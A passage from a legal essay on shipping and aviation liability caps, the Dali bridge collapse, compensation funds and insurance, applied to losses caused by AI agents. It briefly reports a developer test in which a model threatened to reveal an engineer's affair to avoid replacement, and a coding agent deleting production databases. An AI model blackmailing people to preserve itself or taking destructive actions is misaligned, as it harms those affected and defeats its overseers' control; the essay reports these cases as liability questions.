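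The other case was the first in which an English court refused the cap after a full trial. The *Atlantik Confidence*, a bulk carrier loaded largely with steel, caught fire and sank off Oman in April 2013. The owner asked the court to cap the cargo claims at an amount based on the ship's tonnage. In October 2016 Mr Justice Teare found that the master and chief engineer had sunk the ship deliberately at the request of Mr Agaoglu, who controlled the owning company. Mr Agaoglu must have known that the cargo would be lost with the ship, so the company was liable for the cargo claims in full. The ship's insurers had already paid $22 million to a bank, and they spent years trying to recover it.

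Establishing this took three and a half years, and the claimants had to prove a fraud that reached the top of a small company. They would probably have lost if Agaoglu had merely known that the ship was in poor condition and hoped nothing would go wrong.

### The *Dali* and the Key Bridge

Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. Six days later, its owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, petitioned under the 1851 Act to cap their liability at about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship. The State of Maryland, the city, the workers' families and others filed 54 claims. The Daily Record (2024) reported that the claimants told the court they could not negotiate until it ruled on the cap, because $43 million was too far below the cost of replacing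 the bridge, which might exceed $2 billion.

Judge James Bredar therefore planned to try the cap first, over sixteen days starting on 1 June 2026. Synergy might not be entitled to seek one, because a manager has no cap under the Act unless it controls a ship so fully that it is in effect the owner. Bredar decided before the trial that the facts about Synergy's control were in dispute, partly because the ship's safety certificates named Synergy as the operator.

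The evidence on knowledge was unusually direct. In November 2025 federal safety investigators traced the first blackout to a loose signal wire. Prosecutors say the ship blacked out again after power returned because the crew were feeding two generators through a flushing pump, which did not restart by itself. *Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the chief engineer later admitted he had known this was unsafe and had not told the Coast Guard. He also admitted that Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, a Synergy superintendent based ashore, had told him to send the ship's charterer a "convincing" email about fuel consumption to avoid drawing attention to the pump. Nair had told investigators that he did not know about it, according to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*. Nair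 and two Synergy companies deny wrongdoing, and the trial is set for 4 October 2027, according to CBS News in *Criminal trial set for October for operator of ship*.

A ruling on the cap could have depended on which blackout caused the crash. If the loose wire was the cause, there is little sign that anyone in management knew about it. If the ship would have cleared the bridge with the proper pumps, as the indictment alleges, a shoreside superintendent may have known about the cause, and the cap depends on such knowledge under the Act. The same difficulty would arise if an AI model had two weaknesses and its developer knew about only one.

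No court appears to have ruled on the right to the cap. On 12 May 2026 Maryland completed a settlement with the two companies for $2.25 billion, about 51 times the cap they had asked for. The families settled in the last week of May for undisclosed sums. On the morning the trial was due to open, Bredar postponed it indefinitely and said he was "highly frustrated" by the late settlements, AP (2026) reported. Lawyers for the city and county of Baltimore argue that a conviction would decide the matter against the companies, according to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026). If so, the first finding about who knew what may come from a criminal jury, more than three and a half years after the crash.

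The companies settled for $2.25 billion, 51 times their $43.7 million cap, although no court had taken the cap away. The Maryland Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, said that the state had examined the companies' resources and insurance limits and concluded that this was the most it could get. The practical ceiling was therefore the insurance. The companies must also have doubted that the cap would hold. ABA Journal reported that state officials put the cost of a new bridge at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. If the companies expected to owe $4.3 billion without the cap and $43.7 million with it, settling made financial sense only if they put their chance of losing the cap at 52% or more. This estimate is rough, because a new bridge is worth more than an old one and an insured company cannot lose money it does not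 have.

A modern cap like the LLMC's would have served Maryland worse. The American fund can be smaller when a ship sinks, but the *Dali* stayed afloat. She measures about 95,000 tons, so the LLMC's current rates would have produced a fund for property claims of about 44 million SDR, or $59 million, which is close to the American amount. (The convention has a separate and larger fund for deaths and injuries.) But the LLMC's cap would have been nearly impossible to break on the known evidence, because the claimants would have had to show that the people directing the companies knew such a crash was probable. Maryland's bargaining power came more from the chance of breaking the American cap than from the size of the fund.

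The burden of proof probably mattered too. The Maritime Executive's *Criminal Charges Revealed for Chief Engineer of Containership Dali* reports that each officer who stayed in the United States invoked the right against self-incrimination when the civil claimants sought evidence. That silence hurts the owner under the 1851 Act, because the owner has to show that its managers did not know. It would have hurt the families instead under the LLMC, which puts the burden of proof on claimants.

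| Loss | Cap sought | What claimants received | Did the cap break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | About $92,000 in total | About $664,000, by settlement | Never decided |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | $75,000 per passenger | Individual awards with no cap | Yes, after six years |
| Pan Am 103, 1988 | $75,000 per passenger | Reportedly about $500 million in total | Yes, after three and a half years |
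| *Atlantik Confidence*, 2013 | A fund based on tonnage | The right to claim in full | Yes, after three and a half years |
| *Dali*, 2024 | About $43.7 million in total | $2.25 billion for Maryland, $102 million for the federal government, undisclosed sums for families | Never decided |

### Claims that fail whatever happens to the cap

Many people hurt by the bridge collapse have received nothing, for a reason unrelated to the cap. On 25 August 2026 Bredar dismissed most of the remaining economic claims under *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 US Supreme Court decision. In that case, a dry dock had carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the firm hiring the ship sued for the two weeks of use it lost. The claim failed because the firm did not own the propeller. The rule that grew out of the case usually bars people from recovering money they lose because someone negligently damaged another person's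 property.

The longshoremen who had no ships to unload therefore lost their claim. A sugar refinery and a shipping company whose vessels could not reach their berth also lost theirs, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. The city can still claim for a damaged water main, and the county can still claim for debris on its shoreline. Simpson (2026) notes in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* that four cargo claims also survive.

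The rule exists because one accident can cause economic losses almost without end, and courts want a clear limit on who can recover. Ownership of the damaged property provides a clear but arbitrary limit. The rule would be a serious obstacle in the clinic example, where the agent damaged only a diary. A patient who lost a day's wages owned no part of the diary, so an American court could reject her negligence claim against the model developer without considering caps or knowledge.

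The owner and manager of the *Dali* have tried to recover some of their money from the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, which is not entitled to the shipowner's cap. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed their suit on 3 August 2026. It held that another court was a more suitable place for the case, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*, and did not consider whether the ship was defective. Their contract also called for arbitration in London. The owner and manager have appealed, arguing that Hyundai built a "fatally flawed" ship, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*. Hyundai blames the operators for replacing the automatic pumps.

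Maryland plans its own claim against Hyundai. Under the settlement, the state keeps the first $50 million it recovers and gives half of the rest to the ship's owner and manager, according to WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026). If it won $1 billion, the two companies would get $475 million back. Carey expects something similar for ships steered by software, since the software supplier has no cap under the LLMC and claimants will have good reason to sue it instead of the owner.

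### The reward for not looking

If a party can lose its cap because it knew about a danger, it has a reason to avoid finding out. English courts strengthened that incentive under the LLMC. After the container ship *MSC Rosa M* nearly capsized, the claimants argued that deliberately ignoring a danger should count as knowing about it. The judge disagreed and required actual knowledge that a capsize would probably result. The fisherman with the museum map also did better in court because he had not looked at a proper chart.

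Suppose the model developer's liability for the €400,000 clinic loss is capped at €100,000. There is a 10% chance that the model has a fault that makes it misread cancellations, and a faulty model has a 50% chance of causing the loss. A test that would reveal the fault costs €1,000, and repairing the fault would cost €60,000.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost with no test | With a test, and a repair if needed | Does it test? |
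|---|---|---|---|
| The cap never breaks | €5,000 | €7,000 | No |
| The cap breaks if the developer knew of the fault | €5,000 | €7,000 | No |
| The cap also breaks if the developer skipped a required test | €20,000 | €7,000 | Yes |

The expected harm without a test is €20,000, so testing is well worth it for everyone taken together, but a knowledge rule makes the developer avoid finding out about the fault. The rule does lead a developer that happens to learn of the fault to repair it, because leaving it alone would expose the firm to an expected €200,000. With an unbreakable cap, the firm would expect to pay only €50,000, less than the cost of the repair, and would leave the fault in place.

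One remedy is to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as English judges already do in marine insurance. In the 2001 *Star Sea* case, the House of Lords accepted that people count as knowing a fact if they specifically suspect it and decide not to check. This rule would cover a developer whose engineer had raised the cancellation problem and been told to drop it, but not a developer that never tested anything and so never had a suspicion. To cover the second developer, the law needs a list of required tests, as in the last row of the table.

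### The designated person

Regulators have tried to prevent senior managers in shipping companies from being ignorant of safety problems by setting rules for how companies report them internally. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with her bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had earlier asked the company to fit lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers ashore had dismissed the request. The International Safety Management Code, which became mandatory in stages from 1998, was largely a response to this disaster.

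The Code requires each company to appoint a designated person ashore with direct access to top management. This person monitors the safety of each ship and makes sure it gets enough money and support from the office. Crews must report accidents, hazards and departures from the rules, and the company must investigate and correct them. This process leaves dated records that can be used to trace a report from the crew to the board, or to the person who failed to pass it on.

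The Code makes it hard for directors to claim ignorance under a test like the American one. If a report reached them, they knew, and if the system was too poor for any report to reach them, a court may well treat that as their own failing. The Code has much less effect under the LLMC, because a company with no working reporting system has been careless, perhaps grossly, but its directors still did not know that the loss was probable.

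A reporting channel also depends on people being willing to report problems. If the prosecutors are right about the *Dali*, the link between ship and shore worked well enough, but a superintendent used it to help conceal the pump. The Code at least settled in advance which company was responsible for the ship's safety. Agent chains have no comparable rule, but a law could require each service to name one firm responsible for its safety.

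### When an AI developer publishes a failure

Unlike most shipowners, AI developers look for failures systematically and publish many of the results. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, for example, described a test set in a fictional office, in which the model received information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. If an agent built on such a model later blackmailed a real employee, would the published result count as knowledge?

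Under the LLMC test the developer would almost certainly keep its cap, because it knew of a tendency in an artificial setting, but not that this employee would probably suffer this harm. Under the American test it could easily lose the cap, because an owner only has to know of the defect that caused the accident, and the company's officers had approved a report describing it. The wilful misconduct test falls between the two, and the result would depend on what the developer did next. A developer that published the finding and added safeguards would have a good defence, but one that released the model unchanged to customers running unsupervised agents might not.

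The word "probably" is also hard to apply to software. Suppose the developer of the model that misreads one message in 2,000 has measured and published that error rate. The chance that the model will misread any given message is 0.05%. If a clinic group sends it 10,000 messages, the chance of at least one mistake is more than 99%, and across all customers mistakes are certain. Whether the developer knew that a loss "would probably result" therefore depends on whether a court considers a single message, one customer or the whole market.

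When courts decide whether a developer knew that harm was likely, they should look at the particular message or the customer's particular task. Every shipping line knows that it will damage some cargo each year, and nobody thinks it should lose the cap for that. If a measured error rate counted as knowledge, only developers that did not measure theirs would keep their caps. But a developer has a weak claim to protection if it knows of a specific fault that makes a specific harm likely and does nothing about it.

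Publishing a model's known failures also gives deployers knowledge of them. If the developer warns that its model sometimes treats "I may be late on Friday" as a cancellation, a deployer that reads the warning and changes nothing is now the party that acted with knowledge of the risk. This is fair when the notice is clear and the deployer can act on it, for example by requiring a person to confirm each cancellation. It is much less fair when the warning is buried in a long technical report. If such warnings counted, developers would have reason to list every conceivable failure and so put all their customers on notice of everything. A deployer should therefore count as knowing only what a supplier has told it about the kind of task it uses the agent for.

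### Whose knowledge is the company's?

Suppose an engineer at the agent builder notices that the agent cancels appointments when a message is ambiguous. She tells her team leader, who does nothing, and the directors hear of it only after the clinics lose their €400,000. Under the American test, the team leader's knowledge is probably enough to break the builder's cap, because he supervises others. Under the Warsaw and CMR wording, his conduct counts as the company's, but the clinics would have to show that it was wilful and not just lazy. Under the LLMC, the builder keeps its cap, because neither the engineer nor the team leader directs the company.

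The LLMC's approach suits a small firm like Agaoglu's, where one person decides everything. It works badly for a large developer, whose directors may never hear about individual test results, and it favours firms that keep those results from them. Counting every employee's knowledge attributes too much to a large company, because among thousands of researchers there will nearly always be someone who once worried about the thing that went wrong, and internal messages will prove it. A workable middle course, suggested by the Code, would be for each firm to appoint a safety officer with access to the board. The law would then treat the company as knowing whatever reached that officer or a supervisor whose job was to pass it on.

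AI firms also hold records that nobody has read. OpenAI's systems held evidence of the Medicare breach for weeks before its security team found it. The company clearly knew by 12 August, so it would be hard to justify a cap on harm that a prompt warning after that date could have prevented. For the weeks before that, a law could treat a firm as knowing what is in its logs once a fixed period has passed. The period would have to be long enough for a company to search billions of agent runs, and the rule should not give anyone a reason to delete logs early.

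Carey argues that the LLMC's cap will become unbreakable when AI causes the loss, because nobody can show that an opaque system meant to do harm. But the system's intention seems irrelevant, because Article 4 concerns the personal act of the liable party, and software is not a liable party. Claimants would instead ask what the managers knew when they chose to put the system in charge, and emails and test results can show that even if nobody can explain the model. Carey is right that breaking the cap will be difficult, though this was already true with human crews.

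### Making the cap depend on disclosure

A legislature could reverse the incentive by giving the cap only to firms that look for faults and report them. The *Dali* shows how this might work. American law already required the ship to report a hazardous condition to the Coast Guard, and the chief engineer has admitted that he did not report it. If the 1851 Act had made the cap conditional on such reports, the court could have spent an afternoon checking whether anyone had filed one, instead of planning sixteen days of evidence about who knew what. For an agent chain, the equivalent duty would be to run certain tests, report serious results to a regulator and to affected customers within a set time, and either repair the fault or restrict the use that makes it dangerous.

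The last part of that duty is essential because, if disclosure alone preserved the cap, a developer could disclose a dangerous fault, leave it in place and pay no more than €100,000 when it caused the €400,000 loss.

Firms will also disclose less if claimants can use every report against them. In the United States, a statute partly addresses this problem for aviation and shipping by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. Claimants can still prove the same facts from the wreckage, the ship's records and witnesses. A similar rule for AI incidents could keep a firm's report to the regulator out of court. It should leave the underlying logs and test results available, because the clinics have no other way to find out what happened.

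A conditional cap is worth little to a party that would face little liability without it. The developer in the example would lose little by forfeiting the cap if its contracts already limited what the clinics and the deployer could recover, or if a rule like *Robins Dry Dock* barred most claims. Disclosure also does little for the patient, who will not read a notice addressed to the deployer and cannot tell the clinic to use a different agent.

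## People outside the contract: compulsory insurance, mutuals and compensation funds

The usual defences of a cap depend on the claimant being able to declare a higher value or insure the goods, as a shipper can. An outsider such as the patient cannot declare a value to a firm she has never heard of. She may have health insurance, but hardly anyone insures against losing a day's wages because of a fault in an unknown firm's software.

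A cap can still be part of a bargain that leaves outsiders better off. Suppose an injury costs a patient €50,000. Under ordinary negligence law she has a 40% chance of proving fault, and the firm could pay only half of any award, so her claim is worth €10,000 on average. A statute that made the firm liable without fault, capped her claim at €30,000 and required insurance for that amount would triple the claim's value. That gain comes from the strict liability and the insurance. The cap helps her only if insurers would refuse to cover the firm without one, and air law offers some evidence on whether they would refuse.

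### Aircraft that fall on people

A householder under a flight path is in much the same position as the patient. In 1952 governments agreed on a treaty at Rome to cover such people. In the preamble to the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), they promised adequate compensation, but also reasonable limits on liability "in order not to hinder the development of international civil air transport".

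Under the Rome Convention, a claimant has to prove only that an aircraft in flight, or something falling from it, caused the damage. The operator must pay even if it was not at fault, up to a total that depends on the aircraft's weight. Sri Lanka's *Rome Convention Act* (1955) reprints the scale, which is in gold francs. For an aircraft of 50 tonnes, the total is 10.5 million francs, or about $700,000 at the gold price of the time. Nobody can receive more than 500,000 francs (about $33,000) for a death or injury, so 21 deaths could use up the whole sum. This individual limit was four times what the Warsaw Convention then allowed for a passenger, which suggests that the drafters thought people on the ground had the stronger claim.

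Weight is a poor guide to the damage an aircraft can do. For aircraft weighing up to a tonne, total compensation for all victims is capped at 500,000 francs, the same amount that one victim could claim alone. Scott and Hartmann (2024), in *International aviation law on liability*, doubt that the amounts suit small drones, and mention a Chinese lantern that would have weighed almost nothing but caused £6 million of damage in Britain.

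The treaty's rule for dividing a fund that is too small to pay every claim is more useful. If there are claims for both injury and property damage, half of the money goes first to deaths and injuries. The rest is divided proportionally among the property claims and any unpaid part of the death and injury claims. A purely proportional division, like the LLMC's within each of its funds, would give property claims the same priority as injury claims.

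The Rome Convention has 51 parties, and Canada, Australia and Nigeria have left it. Britain, Germany and the United States never joined. Scott and Hartmann call the result a patchwork of national and international rules. British law makes an aircraft's owner liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault and without a cap, and airlines have had no trouble flying there. The European Union requires operators to insure against such damage, with a minimum of 700 million SDR for the heaviest aircraft, but the minimum does not limit what the operator owes. A legislature can therefore require insurance for a fixed amount without capping liability at that amount.

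Within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave a week's notice that they would cancel most cover for damage on the ground from war and terrorism. Governments had to step in so that airlines could keep flying. ICAO then worked on replacements for the Rome Convention, and a conference in Montreal adopted two of them in 2009.

The General Risks Convention covers ordinary accidents. It makes the operator strictly liable up to a cap of between 750,000 and 700 million SDR, depending on the aircraft's weight, according to ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the General Risks Convention*. The cap applies only if the operator proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. An outsider can therefore recover in full from a negligent operator without proving negligence, much as a passenger can under the 1999 Montreal Convention.

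The second treaty covers hijackings and other attacks, for which a single airline could never buy enough insurance. ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification* describes three layers of compensation. The operator pays first, up to the same weight-based cap. An international fund, financed by a charge on every passenger and tonne of cargo, then pays up to another 3 billion SDR (about $4 billion) per event. If losses exceed both layers, victims can claim more from the operator only if they prove that it or its employees acted intentionally or recklessly. The operator can avoid liability for an employee's conduct by showing that it had a proper system for selecting and monitoring staff.

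Neither treaty is in force, because each needs 35 states to join. The first has twelve, according to ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties*, and the second had ten in October 2025, according to the NUS Centre for International Law. The second also needs members whose airports handle 750 million departing passengers a year. ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* lists the totals that nine of the ten have declared, which add up to about 13 million. A fund that depends on a charge per passenger cannot work without the countries that have most of the passengers. A treaty fund for AI would face the same problem if the few countries with the largest developers stayed out.

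### Three layers of money for oil spills

People harmed by oil spills have done better because the tanker treaties are in force and claimants have been paid under them for decades. The shipowner is strictly liable up to a cap, as the *Erika* case showed, and two funds add to what the owner pays.

| Layer | Who pays | Total available for one spill, including the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The owner's insurer, usually a P&I club | 4.51 million to 89.77 million SDR, depending on tonnage |
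| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil by sea | 203 million SDR (about $270 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in the states that have joined it | 750 million SDR (about $1 billion) |

A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or another guarantee up to the owner's cap, and a certificate to prove it. Claimants can sue the insurer directly, which is essential when the owner is a company with no assets besides the sunken ship. The insurer can rely on the cap even if the owner has lost the right to it. It must pay even if the owner misled it or fell behind on premiums. It can refuse if the owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct, but the 1992 Fund still pays in that case.

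Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil a year by sea in a member state pays into the funds. The 1992 Fund keeps a modest working reserve and collects most of the money for a large spill after it happens. This avoids tying up hundreds of millions for accidents that may not happen, and it works because refineries far from the spill can still pay. Shipowners have since agreed to reimburse part of the funds' payouts, so that oil companies do not bear all the cost of badly run ships.

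An equivalent for AI would require the deployer to insure up to a fixed sum and let the patient claim from the deployer's insurer. A levy on the use of models would pay for larger losses. The patient would not need to know which of the four firms made the mistake, or whether any of them was solvent.

### The *Prestige*: more claims than money

In the *Prestige* spill, the layers were too small to cover the damage. The tanker broke in two off north-west Spain in November 2002 with about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board, and the oil also reached the French coast. Under the limits at the time, which were lower than today's, the owner's cap was about €22.8 million, and the 1992 Fund could raise the total to about €171.5 million. Early government estimates put the damage at up to €1 billion.

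The Fund has to treat claimants equally, so it could not pay early claims in full and leave nothing for later ones. In 2003 it decided to pay 15% of each accepted loss, and later raised this to 30%. A fisherman with an accepted loss of €20,000 would at first have received €3,000 from the Fund. The Spanish government advanced money to many of the people affected and took over their claims, so taxpayers bore much of the shortfall. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court put the total damage at more than €1.4 billion, although this included environmental and moral harm that the Fund does not cover.

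After the *Erika* spill three years earlier, the French state and Total had agreed to wait until other claimants were paid, and the Fund was eventually able to pay those claimants in full. This depended on two large claimants volunteering. A statute could require public bodies and firms in the chain to wait until individuals are paid.

Legislators usually learn how large a layer of compensation should be from an accident that exceeds the existing one. Governments created the Supplementary Fund in 2003, largely in response to these two spills, and set its limit at more than five times the total that was available for the *Prestige*.

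### Price-Anderson and bills sent after the accident

American law on nuclear accidents provides much more money. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per reactor. At first the government promised another $500 million. From 1975, a scheme in which reactor owners pay for one another's accidents gradually replaced that promise. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

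| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Charges after the accident | The owners of all the large reactors, about 95 of them | About $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion in total |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically; Congress has undertaken to consider what is needed | No fixed amount |

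The second layer consists of reactor owners' promises to pay, with no money set aside in advance. Each owner would pay over several years, at no more than about $25 million a year per reactor, so victims might have to wait for some of their money. No owner has had to pay yet. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost insurers about $71 million, well below the first layer's limit.

The design depends on the other plants still earning money after an accident at one. That may be optimistic. Japan shut down all its reactors within fourteen months of the Fukushima disaster, and an American operator with an idle reactor would find its bill much harder to pay. The problem would be bigger with AI agents. If a shared fault forced every business to switch off its agent, the bills would arrive just as the income stopped.

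Some proposals would copy nuclear law for AI, but the case for state support differs. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether public money should underwrite private technology in fields that, unlike vaccination, do not clearly produce public goods. The history of the Price-Anderson Act suggests a partial answer, since the government's share was large only while the nuclear industry was too small to carry the risk itself. Some AI firms are already among the richest in the world, so a public guarantee would be hard to justify unless the industry's own layers of cover paid first.

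### How shipowners insure one another

The insurer behind a tanker's certificate is usually a P&I club. These clubs have existed since 1855, when shipowners faced new liabilities that ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover. A club has no outside shareholders. A board of its members sets policy, and professional managers handle claims. Members pay a contribution, known as a call, at the start of the year. If claims are higher than expected, the club can make a further call.

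One careless owner therefore costs all the others money, which gives them a reason to watch one another. Clubs inspect ships and set conditions for cover. They can charge a badly run owner more or refuse to insure it, and few ports or banks will deal with a large ship that has no cover. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) credits the clubs with substantial improvements in safety but offers no data separating their effect from that of regulators and better ships. Club membership did not stop the *Dali*'s crew from using the flushing pump.

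Twelve clubs, which together cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, share their largest claims. In the 2025–26 insurance year, the member's own club paid the first $10 million of a claim, and all twelve clubs shared the part between $10 million and $100 million. Their joint reinsurance covered the part above that, up to $3.1 billion.

Above $3.1 billion, the clubs would have to call on shipowners throughout the group for contributions, and Afroze puts the final ceiling at about $9 billion. Each ship's contribution to such a claim is limited to 2.5% of its property fund under the original LLMC of 1976. For the 10,000-ton ship in the earlier example, whose fund was 1,753,500 SDR, that is about 43,800 SDR, or $58,000. The owners of tens of thousands of ships could probably afford this, since the rest of their ships would still be earning freight after a disaster involving one.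 For oil pollution, however, the clubs limit cover to $1 billion.

The clubs exist to protect shipowners, and outsiders benefit only indirectly. Under a typical policy, the club reimburses a member for what the member has already paid. If the owner goes bankrupt before paying, the club may owe nothing. In 1990 the House of Lords upheld such a clause against cargo owners with claims on insolvent shipowners. The tanker treaty removes this obstacle by allowing a direct claim against the insurer, but only up to the owner's cap. After the *Prestige* spill, Spain's Supreme Court held the ship's club liable for up to $1 billion, far above the cap, and the English courts refused to enforce the judgment. A mutual for AI firms could likewise leave patients uncompensated when a firm goes bankrupt, unless a statute gave them a direct claim against the mutual.

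### What insurers will cover in 2026

Nobody requires the deployer in the clinic example to insure, so whether the patient's claim is worth anything depends partly on what cover the deployer could buy and chose to buy. RAND, an American research organisation, studied insurers' regulatory filings for a September 2026 report. In *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, Hinton (2026) summarises the findings and sorts insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, and a much larger group whose policies do not mention AI.

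The exclusions could especially affect people outside the contract. Verisk, whose standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, introduced optional wording in January 2026 that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. A patient whose infection worsened because an agent had cancelled her treatment would be claiming for bodily injury, one of the excluded harms. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the wording. The insurer W.R. Berkley uses a broader exclusion in some specialist policies, which applies even to what a company tells investors about its use of AI.

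Other insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re covers developers and deployers for poor performance, false outputs, bias and privacy breaches, and AXA XL offers an add-on for firms that build their own AI applications. Specialists such as Armilla and AIUC sell policies that cover only AI. These products may suit a large deployer that wants to reassure its customers, but a small booking company with thin margins is less likely to buy one voluntarily.

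Many businesses would look first to their cyber policy, but that may not help. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) explains that most such policies cover a security event such as an intrusion, whereas an agent can do damage with access that its owner deliberately gave it. The clinic agent had permission to change the diary, and no hacker was involved. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a similar real loss, in which a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS in April 2026.

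Insurers including QBE and Beazley are reviewing or extending their cyber cover for such risks, and Claims Journal reports that most of the industry is clarifying its wording rather than adding exclusions. But some insurers are discussing two exclusions. One is for costly decisions by an agent that worked as designed, which could leave a single clinic without cover for its loss. The other is for losses at many organisations from a single model, which could leave a thousand businesses affected by the same fault without cover.

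A firm may not know whether it is covered until it makes a claim. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a grid published by CyberCube, which models risk for insurers. The grid sets six kinds of AI event against eleven types of policy, with every square left blank for each insurer to fill in. A claim from the clinics could plausibly fall under cyber, professional or technology cover, and three insurers could each argue that another should pay.

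Observers disagree about how serious this is. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing from it. It cites an analysis in which generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and is under strain on five more. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the risk consultant Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it, though her company aims to sell underwriters the evidence they would need to price that cover.

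Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that many of these losses are already covered by policies that do not mention AI, and that cyber insurance also began with a few small products. Their prediction is reasonable for separate, moderate losses like that of the clinics, where insurers can learn from each claim. It is less convincing for a fault that many businesses share, since insurers could collect premiums for years before one season of claims showed that they had mispriced the risk.

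Even in a healthy market, voluntary insurance protects the firm that buys it, and outsiders such as the patient benefit only if the deployer bought enough. Weil and colleagues compare compulsory AI insurance to compulsory car insurance, which guarantees victims at least a minimum amount of compensation. Such a requirement would work only if some insurer had to offer the cover or the firms created their own insurer.

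### Afroze's proposal for mutual pools

Afroze proposes that AI firms form mutual pools, as shipowners do, starting with one each for financial services, human resources and healthcare. Developers and deployers above a certain size would have to join. The threshold might be 10,000 hiring decisions a year for a firm that uses AI to recruit, or 100,000 credit applications a year for one that supplies the software. Compulsory membership would prevent adverse selection, in which careful firms leave and risky ones fill the pool.

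Victims would claim from the pool instead of suing a firm, and would not have to prove fault or work out which company's component had failed. The pool would pay according to standard schedules where possible. It would then seek to recover the money from any member that had been negligent or had broken the rules, such as a developer that had concealed a known flaw. Members' contributions would depend on how widely they used AI and how well they managed it. The pool would also help them with testing and audits.

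This would serve the patient better than anything she has now. The healthcare pool includes administrative software, so it would cover a booking agent, and she would know where to send her claim. But a small deployer below the threshold might not belong to any pool, and the harm to the stranger who lost a place in the Australian gym class falls outside all three sectors. The pools should also pay for harm caused by non-members, just as funds in many countries compensate victims of uninsured drivers.

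The members would also elect the board, which would decide what risks are covered. A shipowners' club can reasonably leave such decisions to shipowners because it exists to protect them. A pool that replaces the victim's right to sue needs patients' representatives on its board, or at least a right of appeal to a court.

### One fault in every member's agent

The hardest test for a pool is a fault its members share. Suppose the 1,000 businesses in the earlier example belong to a mutual with no reserves. It pays the victims €400,000 for each member whose agent fails and divides the bill equally among all members.

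| Members with the faulty model | Total loss | Bill for each of the 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €400,000 | €400 |
| 100 | €40 million | €40,000 |
| 250 | €100 million | €100,000 |
| 1,000 | €400 million | €400,000 |

In the last row, each member pays what it would have owed without the mutual, because pooling moves money from lucky members to unlucky ones, and here every member was unlucky. Reserves would build up slowly. A mutual that charged its members the expected loss of €4 million a year would have €20 million after five years, enough to cover 5% of the loss if the failure came then.

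Afroze acknowledges that AI losses can be enormous, and cites the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage. She proposes adding layers on top of the pools. Each pool might pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

Suppose a shared fault costs the healthcare pool $400 million and the other two pools nothing. If each pool covers its own first $50 million and the three split the rest equally, the healthcare pool pays about $167 million and the others about $117 million each. But hiring and credit software may use the same model, so all three pools could lose $400 million at once. Each would then pay its first $50 million plus $350 million, a third of the remaining $1.05 billion. That total of $400 million is what each would have paid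 without sharing.

The result also depends on what counts as one claim. If each of the 1,000 deployers has a separate claim of $400,000, none reaches $50 million. The healthcare pool would then pay the $400 million alone, even if the other pools had no losses. The agreement between the pools would therefore have to treat all losses from one fault in one version of a model as a single claim.

Reinsurance could bring in money from outside the group, but perhaps not enough. A loss as large as CrowdStrike's would exceed the pools' $500 million by $9.5 billion, more than three times the reinsurance the P&I clubs buy. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's estimate that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. AIUC sells AI insurance, and the figure is a guess about an event with no precedent, but even a tenth of it would exceed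 the clubs' final ceiling. Reinsurers may also hold the same risk elsewhere. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the reinsurance broker's warning that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across many industries and countries at once.

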